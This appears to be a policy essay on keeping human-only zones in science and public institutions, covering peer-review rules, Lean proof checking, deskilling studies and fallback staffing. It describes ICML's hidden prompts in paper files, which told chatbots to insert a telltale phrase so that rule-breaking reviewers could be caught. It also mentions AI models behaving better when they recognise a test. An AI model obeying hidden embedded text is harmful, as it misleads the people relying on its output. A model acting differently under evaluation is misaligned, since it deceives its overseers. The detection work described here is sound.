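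The astronomy figures count papers written with some help from AI. Nearly all authors who declared using AI said they used it for grammar, clarity or editing, and the estimates assume that authors who didn't declare it used it similarly. Using AI to improve grammar does little harm to an independent check, but readers can no longer tell from the prose whether the argument also came from AI.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' AI policies have neither produced reliable disclosure nor restrained AI-assisted writing. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI. In 2025, it began refusing grant applications that AI had substantially developed and limited each researcher to six applications a year. Since October 2026, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics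 has allowed each person only two new papers a month. Limits on submissions are easier to enforce than bans on AI because nobody has to work out whether AI wrote the text. They reduce the load on reviewers but don't stop people from using AI.

AI-written reviews are a more serious problem for the independence of peer review, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that helped write the paper. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* cites a report in *Nature* that 21 percent of reviews at one major AI conference were AI-generated. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) cautions that such estimates probably miss many reviews that people wrote and AI polished.

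Conferences have different rules on using AI in papers and peer review. NeurIPS and FAccT prohibited using language models for the core work of reviewing in 2025, and AAAI supplied official AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). ICLR lets authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose it, and rejects papers whose authors used it extensively without disclosing it.

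ICML created something close to an AI-free zone for its 2026 conference. It had two review policies, one that banned reviewers from using language models and one that allowed some use. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could require the strict policy for their own papers, but those who were also reviewers had to be willing to review without AI. This prevented people from demanding AI-free reviews that they would not give others. The zone was level 2, because the reviewers worked without AI but the papers might still contain AI output.

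To enforce the strict policy, the organisers hid text in the paper files that a person would not see but a chatbot would read, instructing it to include an unusual phrase in the review. This caught 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used AI in more than half of their reviews, according to the LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty*. Many ICML reviewers review because they have submitted papers themselves. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, from 398 such reviewers who had broken the rule they had agreed to (ICML, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026).

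The method rarely flags an honest reviewer, since few people would write the phrase by chance. But it catches only reviewers who give the file to a chatbot and submit the phrase without noticing it, so the true number of violations was probably higher. It will also catch fewer reviewers now that they know about it. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, another scientist, Atito, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and thinks that people blame reviewers too much because they are the visible point of failure.

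Human peer review was unreliable before chatbots. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS showing that a paper's acceptance depended heavily on which reviewers it was assigned. AI may be able to help, since 27 percent of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews in a 2025 trial at ICLR revised them. A ban on AI would make reviews more independent of it without making them good.

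### What science without AI would give up

Research without AI would miss many discoveries. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. It then published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of solutions to problems whose main result had not been improved in at least ten years. In November, an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

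The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". People still have to read the proofs, connect them to other work and decide which ones matter.

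OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A single mistake can spread this way when papers build on one another. The very low withdrawal rate reflects only the errors found on the first day.

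A ban on AI would also harm human welfare less in mathematics than in most other fields. In biology, by contrast, the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without the long experiments researchers once needed. A country that refused to use such tools in medicine would get treatments later than other countries, and some patients would die in the meantime.

### Proofs that people can trust without trusting AI

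Mathematicians can check AI-written proofs with Lean instead of banning AI or trusting it. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step obeys a fixed set of logical rules, whether a professor or an AI wrote it. Someone who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the AI, just as an election auditor who reads paper ballots does not have to trust the scanner.

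None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. About 45 percent of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. The post also explains that Lean code is not enough, because the kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to confirm that the theorem states what its authors meant.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. Nobody could prove it, and that failure would reveal the mistake. Wording that made a theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

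Some papers already do not match their code. OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed that the computer had checked the whole paper.

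Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a valid Lean proof may differ from the written proof beside it. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can replace a faulty step with a sound one, and the kernel will not detect the change. They show such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but mathematicians who study the written version may be learning an argument that no computer has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, though an expert can still check a particular translation.

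The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026, an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers, got past Lean's kernel because of a programming bug. It also got past an outdated copy of a separate checker because of a different bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A third checker had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had modelled that part on the kernel's code. This was a common-cause failure like the ones in Knight and Leveson's experiment, except that it came from copying.

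Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on a rival system, doubts that extra checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main checker missed. He compared using them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. Two days later, de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI had found several more mistakes in its kernel and that the separate checker caught them all. Extra checkers therefore seem to help if people write them independently and keep them up to date.

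The proof assistant Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that its method cannot accept a contradiction (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used this checker on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The checker's creator, Breitner (2026), writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. An AI-free zone should nevertheless keep at least one checker that people wrote and can read, because otherwise it would rely on AI to check AI's work.

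Machine checking can also catch human errors. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 authors. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the whole proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of code, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

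The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The Axiom team had to prove it another way. Experts had relied on the flawed proof for decades, and a rule that kept AI away from human mathematics would have left the flaw in place.

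People now have to check Axiom's work in turn. The final theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena reports that nobody has yet claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, because if the code had described one of these groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list and the claim that the list was complete would be false. But this reasoning does not rule out a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong.

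If an expert could check 20 lines an hour, reading the 5,600 lines would take a manageable 280 hours, or about seven working weeks. The kernel would check the other 43 million lines. Computing power can be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's post describes an attempt to run it that succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A zone that had to borrow computers from the company it was checking would not be very independent.

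### Fields that have no proof checker

Most of science has no equivalent of Lean, which lets computers check mathematical proofs. One of the new checkers can check Lean's entire main library of mathematics in about 100 seconds, but retesting a claim that a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes another five years and new patients. An AI could write a thousand plausible medical papers before researchers recruited the first volunteer, so checking would fall further behind.

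Even a perfect check of the reasoning in a medical paper would not show that its data were true. A program can confirm that an average follows from a table of blood pressures, but not that a nurse measured them or that the patients exist. Someone has to check those facts where the data were collected, whereas a mathematical paper can contain everything needed to verify it.

Social science has the further problem that researchers often disagree about what to measure. In May 2025, a journal published a study which found that ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on students' performance. Other papers cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over concerns about its reliability (Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*). A society would use this kind of research to decide whether AI was doing it good or harm.

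Using AI in place of human subjects could make such mistakes much harder to find. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether people feel they still have a say in local decisions, and it surveys 10,000 simulated citizens because they are cheaper than real ones. The answers would reflect what people wrote before developers trained the model. If real people lost confidence over the next five years, the simulated citizens might still give the same answers.

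Evaluating AI systems has all of these difficulties and one of its own, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use. Evaluators increasingly use AI to write tests and grade answers, even though AI judges tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves. If a developer used one model to approve the next, an error could pass from generation to generation without any person seeing it.

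People may not be able to judge AI models' answers either. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level answers are hard to verify without experts, even in mathematics, where standards of proof are strict. As models improve, fewer people will be able to tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. This is the best argument for letting AI help with evaluation, and for some tasks there may be no alternative. But evaluators can also set tasks whose answers they already know or can check later. They could hide ten errors in a set of accounts and count how many the model reports, or ask it for forecasts and see which come true.

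### Which activities to protect

The case for keeping AI out of science is strongest for measurement, because every later check depends on it. Scientists could still use telescopes and scanners that rely on AI, as long as they keep the original observations in a form that people can examine and collect a small part of the data without AI.

A statistics office, for example, might use AI to estimate hardship among 10 million households from their bank payments. It could also send human interviewers to 2,000 randomly chosen households. If 12 percent of those households said they had skipped meals to save money, the true national figure would probably be within about 1.5 percentage points of that. An AI estimate of 7 percent would then be clearly wrong, or at least measuring something else. The interviews would cost far less than a mistake in national welfare policy.

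AI evaluation comes next. It is a small field, and its results determine how far everyone else relies on AI. People should choose some of the tests, keep them secret from developers, and grade a random sample of answers before they see any AI's verdict. They would grade far fewer answers than an automated evaluation does, but they could tell whether its grades were drifting.

Replication also works well on a sample of results. If a field published 10,000 results a year and human teams repeated 100 of them, chosen at random, they could estimate the share that held up to within about ten percentage points. AI could repeat as many of the others as researchers liked, and may find errors that people have overlooked for decades, as it did in group theory. The human teams would show whether the AI was overlooking something itself.

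The case for keeping AI out of peer review is weaker, because peer review is noisy, takes a great deal of experts' time, and cannot reveal false data when reviewers only read the paper. ICML's arrangement is still worth copying, because it lets people have human reviewers if they review others' work in return. A conference could also compare panels with and without AI, as a court could compare judges, to see whether one tends to reject a kind of paper that the other accepts.

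The case for keeping AI out of scientific discovery is weakest where people can check the results independently. Banning AI from mathematics would give up hundreds of results to avoid errors that a proof checker could catch. People should instead control the definitions, the statements to be proved and at least one proof checker.

The opposing view is that people who only check AI's answers will end up letting it choose the questions. A proof checker can't detect whether everyone is working on the wrong problem, and Hao and colleagues' results suggest that the rewards for using AI already draw scientists towards the same topics, where data is plentiful. Checking may also require skills that people learn by making discoveries. These are good reasons to fund some research without AI, but not to ban AI from the rest. A funder could reserve 2 percent of its grants for people who work at level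 2 on a question of their own choosing, with preference for subjects that have little data. Most of these projects would probably achieve less than they could have with AI, and the funder would have to judge them partly by whether their questions were new.

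## Keeping people able to do the work without AI

People mostly learn to recognise a subtly wrong answer by working out many answers themselves. An AI-free zone needs people with that experience, but a society can lose them without anyone deciding to, through deskilling, in which a person or a profession loses an ability because a machine now does the work. Experienced staff get out of practice, newcomers never learn, and organisations get rid of the posts, tools and records that people would need to do the work by hand.

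### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes industrial plants and aircraft where a computer normally runs everything and a human operator takes over if it fails. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

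An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few small adjustments. Someone out of practice overcorrects, so the process swings around the target, and they can't tell whether a fault or their own clumsy handling is the cause. Operators also take over only when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

People do not stay in practice by watching a machine do the work. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they don't learn it properly from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

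In 1983, former manual operators still ran many automated plants, and people already worried that their successors would not have the same skills. Bainbridge found it ironic that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

An appeals office that used AI for routine cases could have the same problem. Officials would still decide the unusual cases that the AI passed to them, so experienced staff would get some practice. But new officials would have to start with cases that their predecessors saw only after years of easier ones.

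### Pilots who had relied on automation

Some skills last much longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was largely intact, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids switched off.

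They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. None of them had been practising this older way of navigating.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings became false, all but one pilot followed them until the stall warning went off.

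Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots had navigated earlier in their careers, so the experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. The copilot had also been told not to volunteer help, which made the task harder than a real flight. But the results resemble those of a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight declined significantly.

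Judges, statisticians and benefits officials do mostly the second kind of work. They have to keep track of a case, notice when evidence doesn't fit, and decide what to find out next. A judge might still write fluently after losing the habit of checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4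 percent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of the 648 after.

Chance would rarely produce such a large fall, but something other than deskilling might have caused it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not rule out that busier doctors had hurried.

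Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already deskilled. The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjusting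 for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

This trial is better evidence than the Polish study because it was larger and planned in advance. But its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall of up to about five percentage points, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Two other studies are reassuring. A Japanese-led team (Okumura and colleagues) followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided work, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Unaided work improved among doctors who were good at finding adenomas before they had AI. However, the study covered only one centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,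 Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better than those who trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so claims that AI has already made doctors worse go well beyond the evidence. But the AI in that study only marks suspicious spots on a screen, and the doctor still steers the camera and examines the bowel. An AI that reads a case file and drafts the decision takes over more of the thinking, so the colonoscopy results may understate the risk to judges and officials.

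### Learning with AI at hand

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils came from about fifty classes and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost. One group worked from textbooks and notes, another could also use a tutor that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that the researchers designed to protect learning.

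Pupils with the ordinary tutor scored 48 percent higher on practice problems than the textbook group, but once they lost access to it, they scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had it. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the protective tutor gave hints and withheld solutions. Pupils who used it did 127 percent better in practice, and the later harm largely disappeared.

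Working adults can have the same difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others (InfoQ, 2026). The assistant users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

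The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more however they used it.

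In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that students who could use AI while studying scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61 percent of the others. A smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains went mainly to students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it, according to Fan.

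Fan also reviews trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which people did worse on their own after AI had helped them. The harm was mostly among those who had asked the AI for solutions. But in another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and improved a great deal. A likely explanation for these results is that people learn from the part of the work they do themselves. Most of the trials do not prove this, because they randomly assigned access to AI or the type of AI, not how people used it.

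None of these studies can show whether AI is lowering skill across a population. Fan points out that AI companies can observe how millions of people use their systems but not what those people can do unaided, and that experiments measure unaided ability in at most about a thousand people. To find out whether its future judges or statisticians are losing skills, a government would have to test them without AI, and it should start before the skills are lost.

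### Too few newcomers

A profession can also shrink until it is no longer a useful fallback, even if everyone in it stays skilled. Suppose that 10 percent of its members leave each year and nobody joins. After ten years, about 35 percent remain (0.9¹⁰). If recruitment then restarted and training took five years, only about 21 percent would remain by the time the first recruits qualified.

A profession needs a steady supply of trainees to stay at full size. If it has 1,000 members and loses 100 a year, it needs 100 newly qualified members a year. If one trainee in five drops out, it has to admit 125 a year, and if training takes five years, it would have more than 500 trainees at any time. Someone has to pay and teach them, even if AI could do all the work they are training for.

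Fewer students in the United States have recently been choosing computer science, a field that AI has changed a great deal. The decline alone does not show why, since the number might have fallen somewhat anyway after years of rapid growth.

There is also some evidence that entry-level jobs are disappearing. Fan cites two studies that link AI adoption to lower hiring of junior staff. These jobs are where people turn knowledge from university into professional judgment. A company that cuts them saves money immediately but may not notice the lack of experienced staff for ten years.

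Young mathematicians might also reconsider their careers now that AI can prove major results. Those who left would not be available to read proofs and check definitions.

An AI-free zone that has fewer people to recruit from must also find out which applicants can work without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines the records of 10,419 people who practised competitive programming online between 2018 and 2025. Those whose practice showed signs of reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except for those who had qualified for major contests. This is probably because the contests ban AI and so select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. A zone at level 2 or 3 could therefore choose recruits through supervised exams without AI, and would not need to know whether they had used it at home.

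### What organisations throw away

Skilled people also need records and equipment they can use without AI. Suppose an appeals office lets AI organise its case files, and after a few years stops keeping the paper index. Its officials could still judge an appeal, but without the AI they couldn't find the medical report they needed. Bainbridge similarly worried that operators might practise with computer displays that then failed in an emergency, and passed on a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel.

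Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, applies this concern to British financial companies. Most AI rules and standards cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. A separate set of rules, on what regulators call operational resilience, covers whether an important service can continue when something breaks. A bank could satisfy all the AI rules and still have no way to run a service without its AI supplier, a problem Shelby calls the AI resilience gap.

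Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control," and calls a human fallback "fictional" unless it has staff who can still do the work without AI and who do it often enough to stay ready.

Shelby describes a company that uses a chatbot for customers' first questions and keeps a contact centre whose staff could take over. Because the chatbot works well, managers are tempted to cut staff, and eventually too few remain to take the calls. In another example, a company replaces its payment-monitoring software with an AI model and scraps the old system, so it has nothing to return to. Both examples are hypothetical, and Shelby has no data on how common fictional fallbacks are, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to banks.

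### A maintenance routine

To prevent this, an institution can protect posts, train people before giving them AI, schedule work without it, hold unannounced drills, and set a pass standard. Suppose the appeals office lets AI assist and needs only 100 officials, because each decides 1,000 appeals a year instead of 400. If the AI became unusable, the office could handle 40,000 appeals a year if its officials had kept their skills, but only 30,000 if lack of practice had slowed them by a quarter.

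The office first has to decide how much work must continue without AI. Suppose that 30,000 appeals a year come from people with no other income. Deciding these unaided takes 75 officials working at full speed, so the law could require the office to employ at least 75 who have qualified to work without AI, plus some to cover illness. This legal minimum would matter most when AI improved. If 40 officials could then do all the ordinary work, managers would want to cut 60 posts, and without the minimum, the staff available to work without AI would shrink by more than half.

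Those posts also have to be worth taking. Bainbridge describes watching a machine as one of the worst kinds of job, because it is boring and carries heavy responsibility but gives no chance to acquire or keep the skills it requires. Managers at one automated plant had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual control. The appeals office should give its staff real cases to decide. It should not base promotions on how many cases they complete with AI, because anyone who spent time practising without it would look slow.

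New officials would train without AI, perhaps for two years, and get access to it only after passing a test. The experiments on learning partly support this rule, since they show that learners should attempt the work themselves but that an AI that gives hints or explanations may do them no harm. A fallback at level 2 could therefore allow that kind of tutor. If the officials are also meant to provide an independent check, human teachers are safer, because people who learned from an AI may share its mistakes. The test would also give the office a record of what each official could do before using AI, which Casner and colleagues lacked for their pilots.

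How often experienced officials need to practise is uncertain. Pilots' cognitive skills had declined after four months without flying, and the rules that Casner and colleagues describe bar pilots from flying by instruments only after six months of inactivity. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift. If all the officials worked without AI one day in ten, each would decide 940 appeals a year instead of 1,000, and the office would need six or seven more officials. But it could then compare the more than 4,000 appeals a year decided without AI with the rest.

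Practising one day in ten might be too little. The Polish clinics switched their AI on and off by the day, so doctors still did almost half of the later examinations without it. If their decline was real, regular practice did not prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who become used to AI are less motivated and less focused without it. In that case, practice would help only if officials took it seriously, and the office would have to measure the results.

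Unannounced drills test whether the arrangement works on an ordinary day. The office could pick a team in the morning and have it work without AI until the evening, using paper files and whoever is there. Drills should vary. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems.

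The AI should stay on in some drills. Shelby warns that an AI system can keep answering on time and in the right format while its answers get steadily worse. Officials who practise only for outages would not be ready for this. The office could slip in test cases with increasingly bad recommendations and record how long it takes before somebody reports the problem.

People may cheat in drills, even when little depends on the result. In their first pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of programmers in a group barred from using AI used it anyway, and 25 percent did so after a stricter warning. The researchers then switched to a platform that let them record screens. Fan describes a similar problem on an online learning platform, where results rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones after ChatGPT's release. Drills therefore need supervision and locked-down equipment.

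The pass standard should cover both speed and accuracy without AI, because people's results with AI can overstate what they can do alone. This happened in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked.

A short test can also be unfair. Suppose a competent official decides 90 percent of test cases correctly, an incompetent one decides 70 percent correctly, and the pass mark is 17 out of 20. About 13 percent of competent officials would fail and 11 percent of incompetent ones would pass. Combining three 20-case drills, with a pass mark of 49 out of 60, would bring both error rates below 5 percent.

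The office should then count only the officials who pass. If it needs 75 and only 60 pass, it can handle 24,000 urgent appeals a year instead of 30,000, and it should report the lower figure to whoever relies on the fallback.

### Recognising a fallback that exists only on paper

An outsider who has to judge a fallback can compare the claims in the plan with what is actually there.

| Claim in the plan | Sign that it is true only on paper |
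|---|---|
| Named staff will take over | Some have left, or are also the reserve for other services |
| They know how to do the work | None of them has completed a case without AI in the past year |
| They have the tools and records | The old forms are out of date, or the files open only through the AI system |
| The office has tested the plan | Managers announced every drill, used easy cases and stopped after an hour |
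| The office can afford it | The budget has no money for practice, and managers treat the time as lost output |

Staff overlap between plans is especially easy to miss. If three departments each list the same 20 officials as their reserve, each plan looks sound, but an AI failure that hits all three at once leaves them with a third of the staff they expected.

If an office's staff never fail a drill, the drills are probably too easy, since even experienced pilots made serious mistakes when they lost their usual aids. An inspector could pick someone from the list, give them an ordinary case, and ask for a decision by the end of the day without AI.

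## Keeping a zone in place when others gain by using AI

An office that keeps its staff in practice and passes every inspection can still lose its human fallback, because when other offices, firms or countries do the same work faster with AI, it comes under pressure to use AI too. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be stopgaps largely because of this pressure. But the pressure is much stronger for some institutions than for others, and laws can weaken it.

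### The competition as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each keep people in charge of some institution, and both would prefer that neither gave this up. If only one country hands the work to AI, it saves money and attracts business. The table gives invented scores for the four outcomes, with A's score first.

| | B keeps its zone | B drops its zone |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its zone** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
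| **A drops its zone** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its zone, A scores 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its zone, A scores 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping its zone whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop their zones and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had kept them.

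A penalty can change the result. If a country lost 2 points for dropping its zone, A would score 3 rather than 2 by keeping its zone when B kept its own, and 1 rather than 0 when B did not. A government can penalize firms in its country by fining any that break the rule, but governments have no authority above them to do the same. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, makes the usual argument that states in a system with no central authority put their own strength first because they cannot count on help from others.

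Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish each other. Suppose B will drop its zone for good once it sees that A has done so. A then scores 4 a year until B notices and 2 a year afterward, instead of 3 every year. If B notices within a year, A gains nothing overall by dropping its zone, as long as it values next year at least half as much as this one. But if A values each year at 90 percent of the year before, it gains by dropping its zone if B takes seven years or more to notice. A country could easily hide the change that long if its judges kept signing decisions that AI had written. The threat also fails if A expects AI to give it a lead that B can never close, because B could not punish A later.

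The dilemma disappears if a zone is useful enough to the country that keeps it. If a country gains 2 points whenever it keeps its zone, keeping it becomes the better choice whatever the other country does. An honest vote count mostly benefits voters in the country holding the election, so a government has reason to protect it even if every neighbour has stopped protecting its own. Anyone proposing a zone should therefore work out how much of its benefit goes to the country that keeps it.

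### Which institutions feel the pressure

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition pushes societies along paths they might not choose. A state that refuses an effective weapon or a productive machine becomes weaker than states that accept it, and eventually has to adopt it too or submit to them. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism. It describes events better at larger scales, because a whole continent would find it much harder than a town to refuse a technology for generations.

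In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to states' internal organisation. If a new technology makes a different kind of government or economy stronger, competition favours states that adopt it, whether or not it benefits their citizens. Courts and elections are part of a state's internal organisation, so they have no automatic protection from this pressure.

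The general idea has some statistical support. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among states, which makes competition stronger. This suggests that AI-free zones would be easier to keep in a calm period than in a tense one. But the finding is about the speed of adoption, and a country can adopt a technology quickly without using it everywhere. Industrial countries, for example, mechanised their factories and armies but still chose juries from ordinary citizens.

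Elections face the least foreign pressure to use AI. Germany, one of the world's largest economies, still counts its votes by hand. The pressure comes from rival parties at home. A party that gave up AI advertising while its rivals kept using it would probably lose votes, so the parties might accept a ban that applied to all of them. But the legislators who would have to pass the ban won their seats using AI advertising.

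Some courts face more pressure to adopt AI than others. Someone accused of burglary cannot take the case to a faster country, so foreign competition puts little pressure on a rule that only people may convict. But companies often choose in their contracts which country's courts or arbitrators will settle disputes. Cities such as London, Paris and Singapore compete for this work, so a commercial court that took a year longer than its rivals because it barred AI would lose cases.

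Competition in science is fiercest over discovery, where new drugs and weapons are at stake, but most discovery can be left to AI, outside the zone. A statistics office whose staff interview 2,000 households doesn't hold anyone else up. Testing AI systems is harder to reserve for people. A developer that waits three months for human evaluators releases its model three months after a rival that doesn't, and a country that alone required the wait would slow down its own industry. Human-led AI evaluation therefore needs an agreement between countries more than any other zone considered so far.

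### How a human service loses its users

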